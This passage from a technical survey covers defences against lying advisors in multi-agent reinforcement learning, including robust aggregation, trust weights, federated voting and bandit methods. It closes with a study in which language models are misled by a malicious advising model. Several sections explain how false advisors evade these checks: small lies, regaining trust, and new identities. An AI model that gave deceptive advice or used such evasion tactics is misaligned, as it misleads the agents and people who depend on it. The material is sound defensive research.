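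Bhowmick and colleagues also test a soft medoid, a weighted average in which an input's weight falls exponentially with its total distance to the others. A temperature T sets how quickly the weight falls. A low T gives the medoid, and a very high T gives the plain average. With three honest reports of 2.0 and two false reports of 10, the result is 2.00 at T = 1 and 3.84 at T = 10. A larger lie gets less weight, so it doesn't necessarily do more damage. Two liars out of five can add at most about 0.2 × T, which they do with a moderate lie. In tests on a simulated running robot with one attacked agent, the soft medoid had the highest average reward under each of two attacks, one designed against averaging and one against the median.

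Choosing a whole row from a table of Q-values has a serious weakness, because a false advisor can get its row chosen by inflating one value and reporting the rest accurately. Suppose a state has twenty actions and the errors in honest reports have a variance of 0.4. The squared distance between two honest rows is then 20 × 0.8 = 16 on average. If a false advisor reports the true values for nineteen actions and adds 1 to the value of the misleading one, the average squared distance between its row and an honest row is only 20 × 0.4 + 1 = 9. The medoid or Krum would therefore usually choose the false row, which inflates the misleading action's value by twice the gap in the running example. Taking the median separately for each action would raise that value by only about 0.19, so an advisee that receives rows of Q-values should use this method instead.

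### Filtering around the agent's own value

These rules can treat the agent's own estimate like any other report. W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), a filter from research on networks whose members must agree on a number, instead compares the reports with the agent's own value. The agent discards the F highest of its neighbours' values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It applies the same rule to the lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own. In the example with F = 2 and two false advisors, the agent discards the two 10s and keeps the three honest reports.

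Because the agent keeps its own value, the filter works even when most neighbours are false, as long as F is at least the number of false neighbours. Suppose a false value above the agent's own survives. Then the agent has discarded F values at least as high. At most F − 1 of those came from other false neighbours, so at least one was honest. The same argument applies to values below the agent's own, so every surviving value lies between the lowest and highest honest values, counting the agent's own. With F = 3, the advisee in the running example stays at 2.0 even though three of its five advisors lie.

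However, the agent can be sure of learning from honest advisors only if fewer than half of its advisors are false. Suppose its estimate for the best action is 1.5, two honest advisors report 2.5 and three false ones report 0. With F = 3, the agent discards both honest reports along with the three 0s, and its estimate doesn't change. To be sure that an honest correction remains after trimming, the agent needs at least F + 1 honest advisors, or at least 2F + 1 in total if F are false. Five advisors are enough for F = 2. If two of them report 0 and the other three report 2.5, one honest report remains, and a blend at w = 0.85 raises the estimate to 1.65.

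The filter fails quickly if F is too small. With F = 2 and three false 10s, one 10 remains with the two honest reports. If the advisee blends in the average of these three at w = 0.85, its estimate rises to 2.40. Both honest reports are now below its own value, so on the next visit it discards them as well. Only one 10 remains, and blending it in raises the estimate to 3.54.

In a network, a group of agents can also filter out honest values from another group. For example, if there are two groups of five, each agent may be connected to everyone in its own group and one agent in the other. If one group holds the value 2, the other holds 10 and F is 1, every agent discards the single outside value, and the groups never agree. The standard way to rule this out is to require r-robustness. Lee and Panagou define a network as r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group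 contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. Several resilient learning methods require r = 2F + 1, because up to F of the outside values may be false and the filter may remove F honest ones, which leaves at least one honest outside value.

A fully connected network of ten agents is only 5-robust, so this condition guarantees protection for F = 2. The condition is also hard to check. Lee and Panagou note that checking it is co-NP-complete, which in practice means no known method is fast enough for large networks.

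### Agents that see only their own costs

QD-learning, the method of Kar and colleagues for agents with private costs, is close to blending. After each step, every agent corrects its entry for the state and action that occurred:

Q ← Q − β Σ (Q − Q_j) + α [ c + γ min Q(s′, a′) − Q ]

The sum is over the agent's neighbours, Q_j is neighbour j's value for the same entry, and c is the agent's own latest cost. The minimum replaces the usual maximum because the agents minimise cost. With k neighbours, the first correction moves the entry a fraction βk of the way to the neighbours' average. For five neighbours and β = 0.03, that fraction is 0.15, which matches a blend at w = 0.85. QD-learning differs in that it applies the blend and the learning update together and shrinks both weights over time.

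Later variants protect QD-learning by filtering out extreme neighbour values before the sum. Lee and Panagou explain why these variants generally reach only near-optimal values. An agent may discard a neighbour's value while that neighbour still uses the agent's own, and this one-way influence shifts the average. Suppose four agents' costs imply a value of 2 and a fifth agent's costs imply 7. The correct shared value is the average, 3. With F = 1, the four discard the 7, but the fifth keeps three of their 2s, so the group ends up close to 2.

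Agents that share a reward function mostly avoid this problem, because the honest values agree once everyone has learned the task.

Lee and Panagou's own method, FRQD-learning, replaces the filter on extreme values with its check for at least 3F + 1 matching copies. Here F is the largest number of links that the attacker can corrupt in each round of messages. The agents proceed as follows:

- Each agent sends its Q-value, with its identification number, to all its neighbours.
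- Each agent removes messages that carry its own number and numbers that appear more than once, and passes the others on to its neighbours.
- For every other agent in the network, it counts the identical copies of that agent's value and accepts the value if there are enough of them.
- It then performs the QD-learning update with the accepted values.

The threshold follows from the number of copies the attacker can falsify. A corrupted link can affect both agents it connects, so up to 2F agents may hold a false copy after the first round. The attacker can falsify F more copies in the second round, for a total of at most 3F. Any value that meets the threshold must therefore be the one its sender sent.

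To ensure that enough true copies arrive, the method requires any two agents to have either no common neighbours or at least 6F + 1, counting a direct link between them as one common neighbour. The pairs with enough common neighbours must also connect the whole network. The attacker can corrupt 3F of the 6F + 1 routes between such a pair, which leaves the 3F + 1 that the check requires. The check then works in both directions for every pair, so influence is mutual again, the original convergence proof for QD-learning applies, and all agents reach exactly the optimal values. The condition on common neighbours is easy to verify but requires many links. In a network of ten agents built by Lee and Panagou's recipe for F = 1, seven agents must be connected to everyone.

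They tested FRQD-learning on such a network, where ten robots had to complete six tasks in order, with two robots per task. The costs depended on the task and the pair, and each robot knew only its own costs. In every round of messages, the attacker picked one link at random and replaced the values on it with 10,000. With FRQD-learning, the agents' values converged to those of an attack-free run, and they found the best pair for all six tasks. A resilient version of QD-learning that filters extreme values chose the wrong pair for tasks 1, 4, 5 and 6. For task 1, it chose robots 2 and 9 instead of 1 and 2.

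A value of 10,000 is easy to filter out when initial values lie between 0 and 50, so the filtering method's errors probably came from discarding honest values rather than accepting false ones. The simulation covers only one network and one kind of attack, so it mainly illustrates the proof.

FRQD-learning protects only messages between honest agents, so an advisee with Byzantine advisors would need another defence against false reports from the advisors themselves. A lying advisor might fail to reach the threshold only if it told different neighbours different things.

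### Pooling experience instead of values

A median gives an advisor with three visits to a state as much influence as one with three hundred. Weighting reports by experience would be more accurate, but a liar could claim a million visits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, address this for agents that explore separately and send summaries of their observations to a trusted central server. For each quantity it wants to estimate, the server receives an average and a number of observations from each of m agents, a share φ of which may be false. Their procedure, Weighted-Clique, has four steps:

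- Reduce the 2φm largest observation counts to the next largest one.
- Give each agent's average a confidence interval, which is narrower the higher its count.
- Find the largest set of agents whose intervals all share a common point.
- Average that set, weighting each agent by its reduced count.

Suppose three honest agents each report a mean of 2.0 from 100 observations with a standard deviation of 2, and two false agents report a mean of 10 from a million observations. The first step reduces all the counts to 100. At a 95% confidence level for the whole procedure, each interval extends about 0.65 to either side of the reported mean. The three honest intervals overlap and the false ones are far from them, so the estimate is 2.0.

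False agents do more damage when their reports stay close to the honest ones. If both report 3.3, their intervals still touch the honest agents' intervals, and the estimate rises to 2.52, just high enough to rank above the best action in the running example. With 400 observations per agent, the intervals are half as wide, and the highest estimate the false agents can produce is 2.26. The damage shrinks as the honest agents collect more data, much as it does for the median.

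The first step also reduces an honest expert's count. Chen and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable, since the server can't tell an expert from a liar who claims to be one. The estimator works as long as fewer than half of the agents send false reports. The guarantees for the complete learning algorithms built on it hold only if that share is below about one third.

Chen and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly to Q-value sharing. Its confidence intervals assume independent observations of the same quantity, but a Q-value mixes old rewards, new rewards and earlier advice. To use it, advisors would have to keep a separate record of their own observations.

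### Training separate policies and taking a vote

In federated reinforcement learning, agents train one shared policy by sending proposed updates to a server. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, found that coordinated false updates can defeat the existing robust rules in this setting, including the median, the trimmed mean and one designed for federated reinforcement learning. Small errors in each round can add up over training, as they do in repeated blending.

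This defence keeps errors in one group from affecting the others. The server divides the agents into groups that don't overlap, and each group trains its own policy with a robust rule. Each policy then proposes an action, and the method takes the majority choice. If actions are continuous, such as a motor force, it instead takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposals.

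A malicious agent belongs to only one group, so it can spoil at most one vote. If five groups would all choose the same action without an attack, two malicious agents cannot change the result. The proof for continuous actions also requires the number of malicious agents to be below half the number of groups, so at most two for five groups, but it only limits how far they can move the action.

The tests used nine malicious agents out of thirty, far more than these guarantees cover. On a pole-balancing task, the rule designed for federated reinforcement learning scored 101 under attack when all agents trained one policy. When five groups voted, it scored 500, the same as without an attack. The scores also stayed close to the attack-free level when 40% of the agents were malicious.

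The arithmetic of group majorities may explain these results, which Fang and colleagues' proof cannot. If the five groups have six agents each, nine attackers can make up half of three groups only if exactly three land in each. With random groups, the chance of that is about 0.6%. In nearly every case, then, at least three groups have an honest majority, and their robust rules have a reasonable chance of working. Groups that used a plain average remained vulnerable even with the vote, which supports this explanation.

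An advisee could apply the same idea to Q-values by keeping a separate table for each advisor and updating all of them from its own rewards. With five advisors, two liars could corrupt only two tables, however often the advisee blended in advice, and the other three would still be a majority. Each table would contain only one advisor's advice, so honest errors would no longer average out within it, and the advisee would need five times the memory.

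## Checking advisors against the agent's own returns

A median of five reports fails when three of them are false, and no rule based only on the reported values can tolerate false reports from half or more of the advisors. But the agent can also test the reports against its own rewards, which no advisor can alter. If three advisors report 10 for the misleading action and two report 2.0, the agent can find out who is right by trying the action, which gives it 2.0.

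In a talk on consensus, where partly untrustworthy agents in a network must agree on a number, Nedich (2026) similarly argued that an agent can learn whom to trust over time if it has side information. Akgün, Dayı and colleagues, in *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems*, derive a protocol for this in which agents receive noisy observations of one another's trustworthiness. A Q-learning agent can use its own rewards as the side information.

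### A trust weight for each advisor

A simple method gives every advisor a trust weight that starts at 1. On each visit to a state, the agent does the following:

- It averages the reports, counting each in proportion to its sender's trust weight, and blends the result into its own estimates.
- It takes the action with the highest estimate and works out the outcome, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is also the target of its learning update.
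- It compares the outcome with the value that each advisor promised for that action.
- It multiplies each trust weight by 1 − 0.5 × |promise − outcome| / 10, where 10 is the width of the range of possible values.

An advisor that reports 10 when the outcome is 2 is wrong by 80% of the range, so it keeps 60% of its trust weight, while an advisor that reports 2 keeps all of its weight. The table uses the running example, in which three of the five advisors are false and the agent's own weight is 0.85.

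| Round | Trust in each false advisor | Weighted average advice | Value the agent acts on | Trust after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.80 | 2.72 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 5.79 | 3.12 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 4.81 | 3.28 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 3.96 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 3.30 | 3.17 | 0.08 |

The agent still chooses wrongly in all five rounds, because a lower trust weight reduces the effect of later advice but doesn't remove the false advice already in the table. The learning update has to remove it. The agent returns to the best action on the tenth visit, after losing 4.5 in total. Without trust weights, three false advisors would mislead it permanently.

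If all five advisors lie, their trust weights fall together and the weighted average stays at 10, so the agent should also multiply the advice weight of 0.15 by the average trust weight. As long as the agent keeps trying the action, the advice weights add up to at most 0.15 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.375, and false advice can add no more than 3.0 to the estimate over all of training. This works like the shrinking advice weights described earlier, except that accurate advisors keep their influence.

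An agent can check more of its advisors at once if they share Q-values rather than actions. Every advisor has then estimated the value of whichever action the agent tries, so the agent can compare the outcome with all of their estimates. If advisors only recommend actions, the agent can check only those that recommended the action it took.

The check can fail because the outcome includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the misleading action gives an immediate reward of 0.2 and leads to a state worth 2.0, so its true value is 0.2 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.0. If false advisors have already raised the agent's estimate for that next state to 10, the outcome is 9.2. A false report of 10 then looks nearly right and an honest report of 2.0 looks badly wrong, so the check penalizes the honest advisors.

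To prevent this, the agent can calculate outcomes from a second table that it never blends advice into. This table's entries are too low early in training, which makes honest advisors' reports look too high, so the agent should probably learn alone for a while before scoring advisors. It could also add up the rewards it receives until the episode ends, but that total depends on every later move, including random ones.

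### Peer Learning

Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, developed a trust mechanism for agents that share actions. Each agent works in its own copy of the environment, asks all its peers what they would do in its current state, and chooses among their suggestions and its own. The paper treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown average payoffs and must balance trying them out against using the best one so far. Here the options are the peers, whose payoffs change as they learn.

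After following a peer's suggestion, the agent updates its trust v in that peer:

v ← (1 − α)v + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent itself would choose in the next state, and a is the action it would choose in the current state without advice. The bracketed term is therefore the gain from following the peer instead of acting alone. In the two-action state, an agent that knows the true values gains 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 by following a peer to the misleading action. The agent follows each peer with a probability proportional to exp(v/τ), where the temperature τ can fall during training so that small differences in trust have more effect on which peer it follows.

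The trust learning rate α is 0.99, so the score depends almost entirely on the latest outcome. A peer with a score of 0 that gives the bad suggestion drops to −0.495, but one harmless suggestion brings it back to −0.005. Such a high rate suits peers whose skill changes quickly, but it also lets a liar recover almost at once if the agent gives it another chance.

Derstroff and colleagues add two other scores. One rates a suggested action by the agent's own Q-value for it before the agent acts, which helps little until the agent has learned something. The other is a trust score that all agents share, so they can learn from each other's bad experiences. However, a liar that could write to the shared record could also discredit honest peers. The main experiments weighted all three scores equally.

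In the test with a bad advisor, the agents had to walk from the centre of a square room to a random goal on its edge, while one adversary always suggested moving away from the goal. The only reward came at the goal, so bad and good steps along the way earned the same reward, and agents could detect the adversary only from the value of the next state. Learning curves show that the group still did better than an agent learning alone. However, the test used only one adversary, so it provides little evidence about false majorities.

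The results without adversaries suggest that trust scores matter mainly when an advisor gives bad advice. In a room of 21 × 21 cells, the average reward over training was 72 with trust scores, 68 when agents picked among the suggestions at random and 46 when they learned alone. In a room of 27 × 27 cells, the figures were 58, 69 and 32. Much of the benefit of honest advice here seems to come from trying a wider range of actions, which doesn't require knowing which advisor is best.

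### Choosing advisors with noise, and rating them in advance

*Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group as DA-RL, addresses lying advisors. The student adds random noise to the rewards associated with its possible teachers, then uses the noisy rewards to choose among them. As in DA-RL, the noise comes from differential privacy, and here it limits how much any one malicious agent can affect the choice.

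Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *More Than Privacy*, a survey, describe the selection step as an exponential mechanism. This picks each option with a probability proportional to

exp( privacy budget × score / (2 × sensitivity) )

where the sensitivity is the most that one record can change a score. Suppose the score is an advisor's average outcome, and outcomes range from 0 to 10. An honest advisor averages 2.5 and a false one 2.0. With a budget of 1 and ten outcomes each, one outcome can change an average by 1, so the agent picks the honest advisor only 1.3 times as often as the false one. With a hundred outcomes each, it picks the honest advisor twelve times as often. The noise therefore weakens the filter most at the beginning, when the agent needs advice most.

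Each request uses up some of the privacy budget, and the agents stop communicating when it runs out. This also limits how often false advice can enter a table. According to the survey, when malicious agents were present, the method earned more reward, learned faster and needed less communication than a scheme in which agents broadcast their requests. The survey lists one drawback, which is that the method never identifies the malicious agents. An agent therefore cannot exclude them, though it also never excludes an honest advisor by mistake.

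An agent can rate a fixed source of advice before relying on it. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) presents one algorithm that evaluates an advisor and another that uses its recommendations during learning. A Q-learning agent can evaluate an advisor by learning the value of following it, replacing the maximum in the target with the value of the action the advisor recommends. In the two-action state, an advisor that always recommends the misleading action would get a rating of 2.0, compared with 2.5 for the best policy.

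Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to fixed points and report that the algorithms withstand poor advice. However, they consider advisors that are imperfect rather than hostile, such as the physical models that fire services use to predict how a wildfire will spread. A hostile advisor could give good advice during the evaluation and lie afterwards.

### What checks cost, and how liars can evade them

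The agent loses reward whenever it tests a bad action. In the running example, it loses 0.5 each time it tries the misleading action. It doesn't have to take this loss in every state, because its trust in an advisor applies across states. Once it has caught an advisor lying in a few states, it can discount that advisor's reports everywhere else, including in states where a mistake would lose much more reward. It can also use its random moves as tests, since it makes those anyway.

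But the agent can check reports only about actions it tries, so falsely low reports are harder to catch. Suppose three of the five advisors report 0 for the best action and tell the truth about the misleading one. The agent takes the best action on its first three visits, and its trust in the liars falls to 0.67. On the fourth visit, the blended estimate for the best action drops below 2.0, and the agent switches to the misleading one. After that, it can check the false reports only through a random move, which it makes on one visit in twenty.

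An agent can avoid this by trying the action with the highest value reported by any advisor whose reports have not yet proved false. The two honest advisors report 2.5 for the best action, so the agent tries it, gets 2.5 and refutes the three reports of 0. If the three liars instead report 10 for the misleading action, the agent tries that first, gets 2.0 and refutes all three. With accurate honest advisors and no noise, each liar can cause at most one wasted test before the agent drops it, and one honest advisor is enough for the agent to find the best action, however many liars there are.

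When outcomes are noisy, the agent needs more tries to detect a false promise. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, a promise of 10 for an action worth 2.0 is off by four standard deviations, so one or two tries are enough to expose it. A promise of 2.6 is only 0.6 too high, and the agent needs about 44 tries before the average error reaches two standard errors. If most advisors make that promise, the agent could lose about 22 over those tries. A small lie can promote only an action that is nearly as good as the best one, but it can go undetected long enough to do more total damage than a large lie.

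To catch small lies, the agent should average the signed errors, so that noise above and below the true value cancels out. The rule in the table uses absolute errors, which barely distinguish a slightly dishonest advisor from an honest one. With the same noise, an honest advisor would have an average absolute error of 1.60, and one that overstates returns by 0.6 would have 1.67.

Liars can also exploit a trust score that averages an advisor's error over its whole record. After 100 accurate promises, an advisor can make fourteen promises that are each 8 too high and still have an average error below 1. The multiplying rule doesn't have this problem, because accurate promises never raise a trust weight above 1 and the first lie lowers the weight by the same amount whenever it comes.

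Letting trust recover can also let false advisors regain influence. Once the agent has returned to the best action, their reports about that action are accurate. If each accurate report closed a tenth of the gap between an advisor's trust weight and 1, a liar at 0.01 would be back above 0.5 after seven reports. Trust should therefore recover much more slowly than it falls. Some recovery is still desirable, since an honest advisor that was wrong early in its own training may later become the best one available.

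A record of past behaviour can't protect the agent from an advisor that tells the truth until the agent reaches the one state where a mistake is disastrous. In that state, the agent has to rely on clipping and a high weight on its own estimate, which limit the effect of any single report.

An advisor that loses the agent's trust by lying may return under a new name. If new advisors start with a trust weight of 1, the liar regains that weight each time. Starting them at zero until they have made ten accurate reports on actions the agent tries forces the liar to give that much sound information before each new chance to lie. Honest latecomers must go through the same trial period. In a fixed team of robots, authenticated identities solve the problem with less overhead.

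A poor scoring rule can give odd results even when none of the teachers is malicious. In an experiment separate from their tests of wrong advice, Mesto and Cruz let an agent choose among five teachers that had learned to reach the same goal with different rewards. The agent always picked the teacher with the highest total of past rewards. It chose the teacher trained with the lowest goal reward, 5, in 93.16% of interactions, and the one trained with a goal reward of 100 in 1.49%.

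Mesto and Cruz suggest that teachers with small penalties per step do better during early failures, and that an early lead then sustains itself. The penalties can't be the whole explanation, because another teacher had both a smaller penalty (0.01 against 0.05) and a larger goal reward (10). The teachers had also trained from different starting positions and with different amounts of exploration, so the favourite may have given better directions. Still, ranking advisors by total gain favours whichever one the agent already uses. For example, an advisor followed 100 times for a gain of 0.1 each time outranks one followed three times for a gain of 1 each time. The agent can avoid this bias by ranking advisors by their average gain per try and occasionally trying the others.

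### Entering advice only once

An agent can also protect itself without assessing its advisors, by taking advice about a state only on its first visit. It uses the reported values as the starting entries in its Q-table and then learns only from its own rewards. Q-learning reaches the correct values from any finite starting point, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rates meet the conditions given earlier for shrinking advice weights. Under these conditions, false advice wastes exploration, but the agent still learns the optimal policy.

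Potential-based reward shaping can change an agent's rewards without changing how its policies rank. It assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum over an episode, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so only the first and last remain. If the final state's potential is zero, every policy's total changes by −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues credit this guarantee to Ng et al. (1999) and Wiewiora et al. (2003), but note that shaping rewards with expert demonstrations undermines Q-learning's convergence guarantees.

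Wiewiora also showed in 2003 that shaping of this kind is equivalent to choosing starting values. The proof compares an agent that receives the shaped reward with one that receives the plain reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The error in the first agent's update is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and rearranging it gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

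which is the error in the second agent's update. Given the same experiences, the two agents make the same corrections, and their tables always differ by exactly Φ. A potential raises all actions in a state equally, so a report about one action has to go in as a starting value for that entry.

In the running example with three false advisors, the agent would set its initial value estimate for the misleading action to 6.8, the average of the reports. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls below 2.5 after 22 tries, which lose the agent a total of 11 in reward. An agent that blends the reports into its estimate on every visit loses reward at the same rate at first, but never recovers.

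The agent can recover sooner by treating the advice as a fixed number of observations, n₀, and using a learning rate of 1/(n₀ + n) on its nth try. After n tries, the advice makes up n₀/(n₀ + n) of the estimate. With n₀ = 1, nine tries bring the misleading action's estimated value below 2.5. A larger n₀ makes better use of honest advice, but the number of tries needed to correct a false report grows in proportion to n₀.

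Falsely low starting values still do more harm than falsely high ones, because the agent seldom tries an action that looks bad. If each entry starts at the highest report, clipped to the possible range, a single honest advisor is enough to keep the best action from starting too low. Entries may start too high instead, but the agent corrects these by trying the actions.

False starting values harm the agent again in every state, since it doesn't learn who supplied them. It also can't benefit when its advisors improve. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues similarly criticise shaping advice that stays fixed throughout training, because agents in a shared environment need to adapt as others change their behaviour. Trust weights address both problems, so an agent could combine the two methods by asking only advisors with a good record and entering each answer once.

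In the method of Ba and colleagues, advice changes only the probability of choosing each action, so false advice can waste moves but cannot directly falsify a value in the table. Each teacher reports its own "prestige", the square root of its visits to the state multiplied by its confidence, and the student uses it to weight the teachers. A dishonest teacher could report any prestige, but it can gain a trust weight only through outcomes.

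### Bandits with malicious peers

The harm that lying agents cause is easier to analyze theoretically in the bandit problem, which is reinforcement learning with a single state. Several agents face the same K actions, called arms, and recommend arms to one another. Regret measures an agent's performance as the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. Earlier work assumed that every agent recommends the arm it believes to be best. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) adds malicious agents, which may recommend any arm.

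A rough count shows what is at stake. Suppose every other arm pays Δ less than the best one on average. Over T rounds, an agent has to try a worse arm about (log T)/Δ² times to rule it out, leaving constants aside, and each try costs Δ. Testing one arm therefore costs about (log T)/Δ, and an agent learning alone has a regret of about

K × (log T)/Δ

If n honest agents divide the arms among themselves, each tests K/n of them and learns the best arm from the others, so its regret falls to about (K/n) × (log T)/Δ. If the agents test every recommendation, a single malicious agent can undo this reduction by recommending all the bad arms one after another.

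The defence is again to check advice against returns. An agent stops listening to a peer for a time if the arm that the peer recommended does not prove to be the best it has tried, and it makes the break longer after each failure. Each of m malicious peers can then waste roughly one arm's worth of testing, which gives a regret of about

(K/n + m) × (log T)/Δ

With 100 arms, 20 honest agents and 5 malicious ones, each honest agent has to test about 10 arms instead of 100. Cooperation loses its advantage over learning alone at 95 malicious agents, or 83% of the group. The one-half limit does not apply because the agents test the recommendations instead of counting them.

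Checking advisors this way comes close to guaranteeing that an agent does no worse than it would learning alone. Testing an arm loses the same expected reward whoever recommended it, and there are only K arms, so liars cannot push the regret from testing above the order of K × (log T)/Δ. But this bound leaves out the time before an agent hears about the best arm, when it may use a worse one in every round. That delay can be long in a sparse network, where an agent may wrongly stop listening to its only honest neighbour. An agent can limit the delay by also slowly exploring all the arms itself.

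Advice is worth having when K/n + m is less than K. With only two actions, two liars are enough to push it above K, and the agent may as well test both actions itself. A grid with 1,230 states and four actions has 4,920 entries to learn, so a few liars add little to the work if an agent that catches a liar in one state ignores it in all the others. Applying the bandit formula to a grid is only an analogy, since a bandit has no next state whose value could be wrong. Still, regret that grows with log T is far better than the result of blending on every visit, where a misled agent loses the same amount per visit for as long as training lasts.

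### Language models that receive malicious advice

Large language models now advise one another, and recent tests show a similar need to keep advice separate from evaluation. In the first version of *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026), five models solved box-pushing puzzles while another model advised them. Models that were good at the puzzles were not necessarily good at detecting misleading advice, even when their instructions mentioned possible deception.

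A later version tested six models on web navigation, online shopping and merging computer code. Robinson and colleagues also had the models rate, from −1 to 1, the situation the advised action would lead to. The ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models could therefore distinguish good advice from bad fairly well when they rated where it would lead, but bad advice still misled them during the task.

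The proposed remedy uses separate queries to extract the advised action, rate the resulting situation without access to the advice, and choose an action independently. The system uses the ratings to update a trust value λ between 0 and 1. If the advised and independent actions differ, it follows the advice only when λ exceeds τ, an estimate of the model's own ability at the task.

With the settings in the paper and the average ratings above, λ falls from 0.50 to 0.26 after five pieces of malicious advice and rises to 0.79 after five pieces of helpful advice. A model with an ability of 0.8 would therefore begin to follow a good advisor only after the sixth piece of helpful advice. This delay fits the measured results. The remedy improved the solve rate by 36.4% on average when the advice was malicious, but reduced it by 17.2% when the advice was helpful. A simple warning in the instructions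 improved the solve rate by 18.1% with malicious advice and reduced it by 15.6% with helpful advice.

The remedy uses only the model's own ratings, not rewards from the environment. It can work because these models can already judge many situations before they act. A Q-learning agent with an empty table cannot, so it has to take real steps in the environment to make its first checks.
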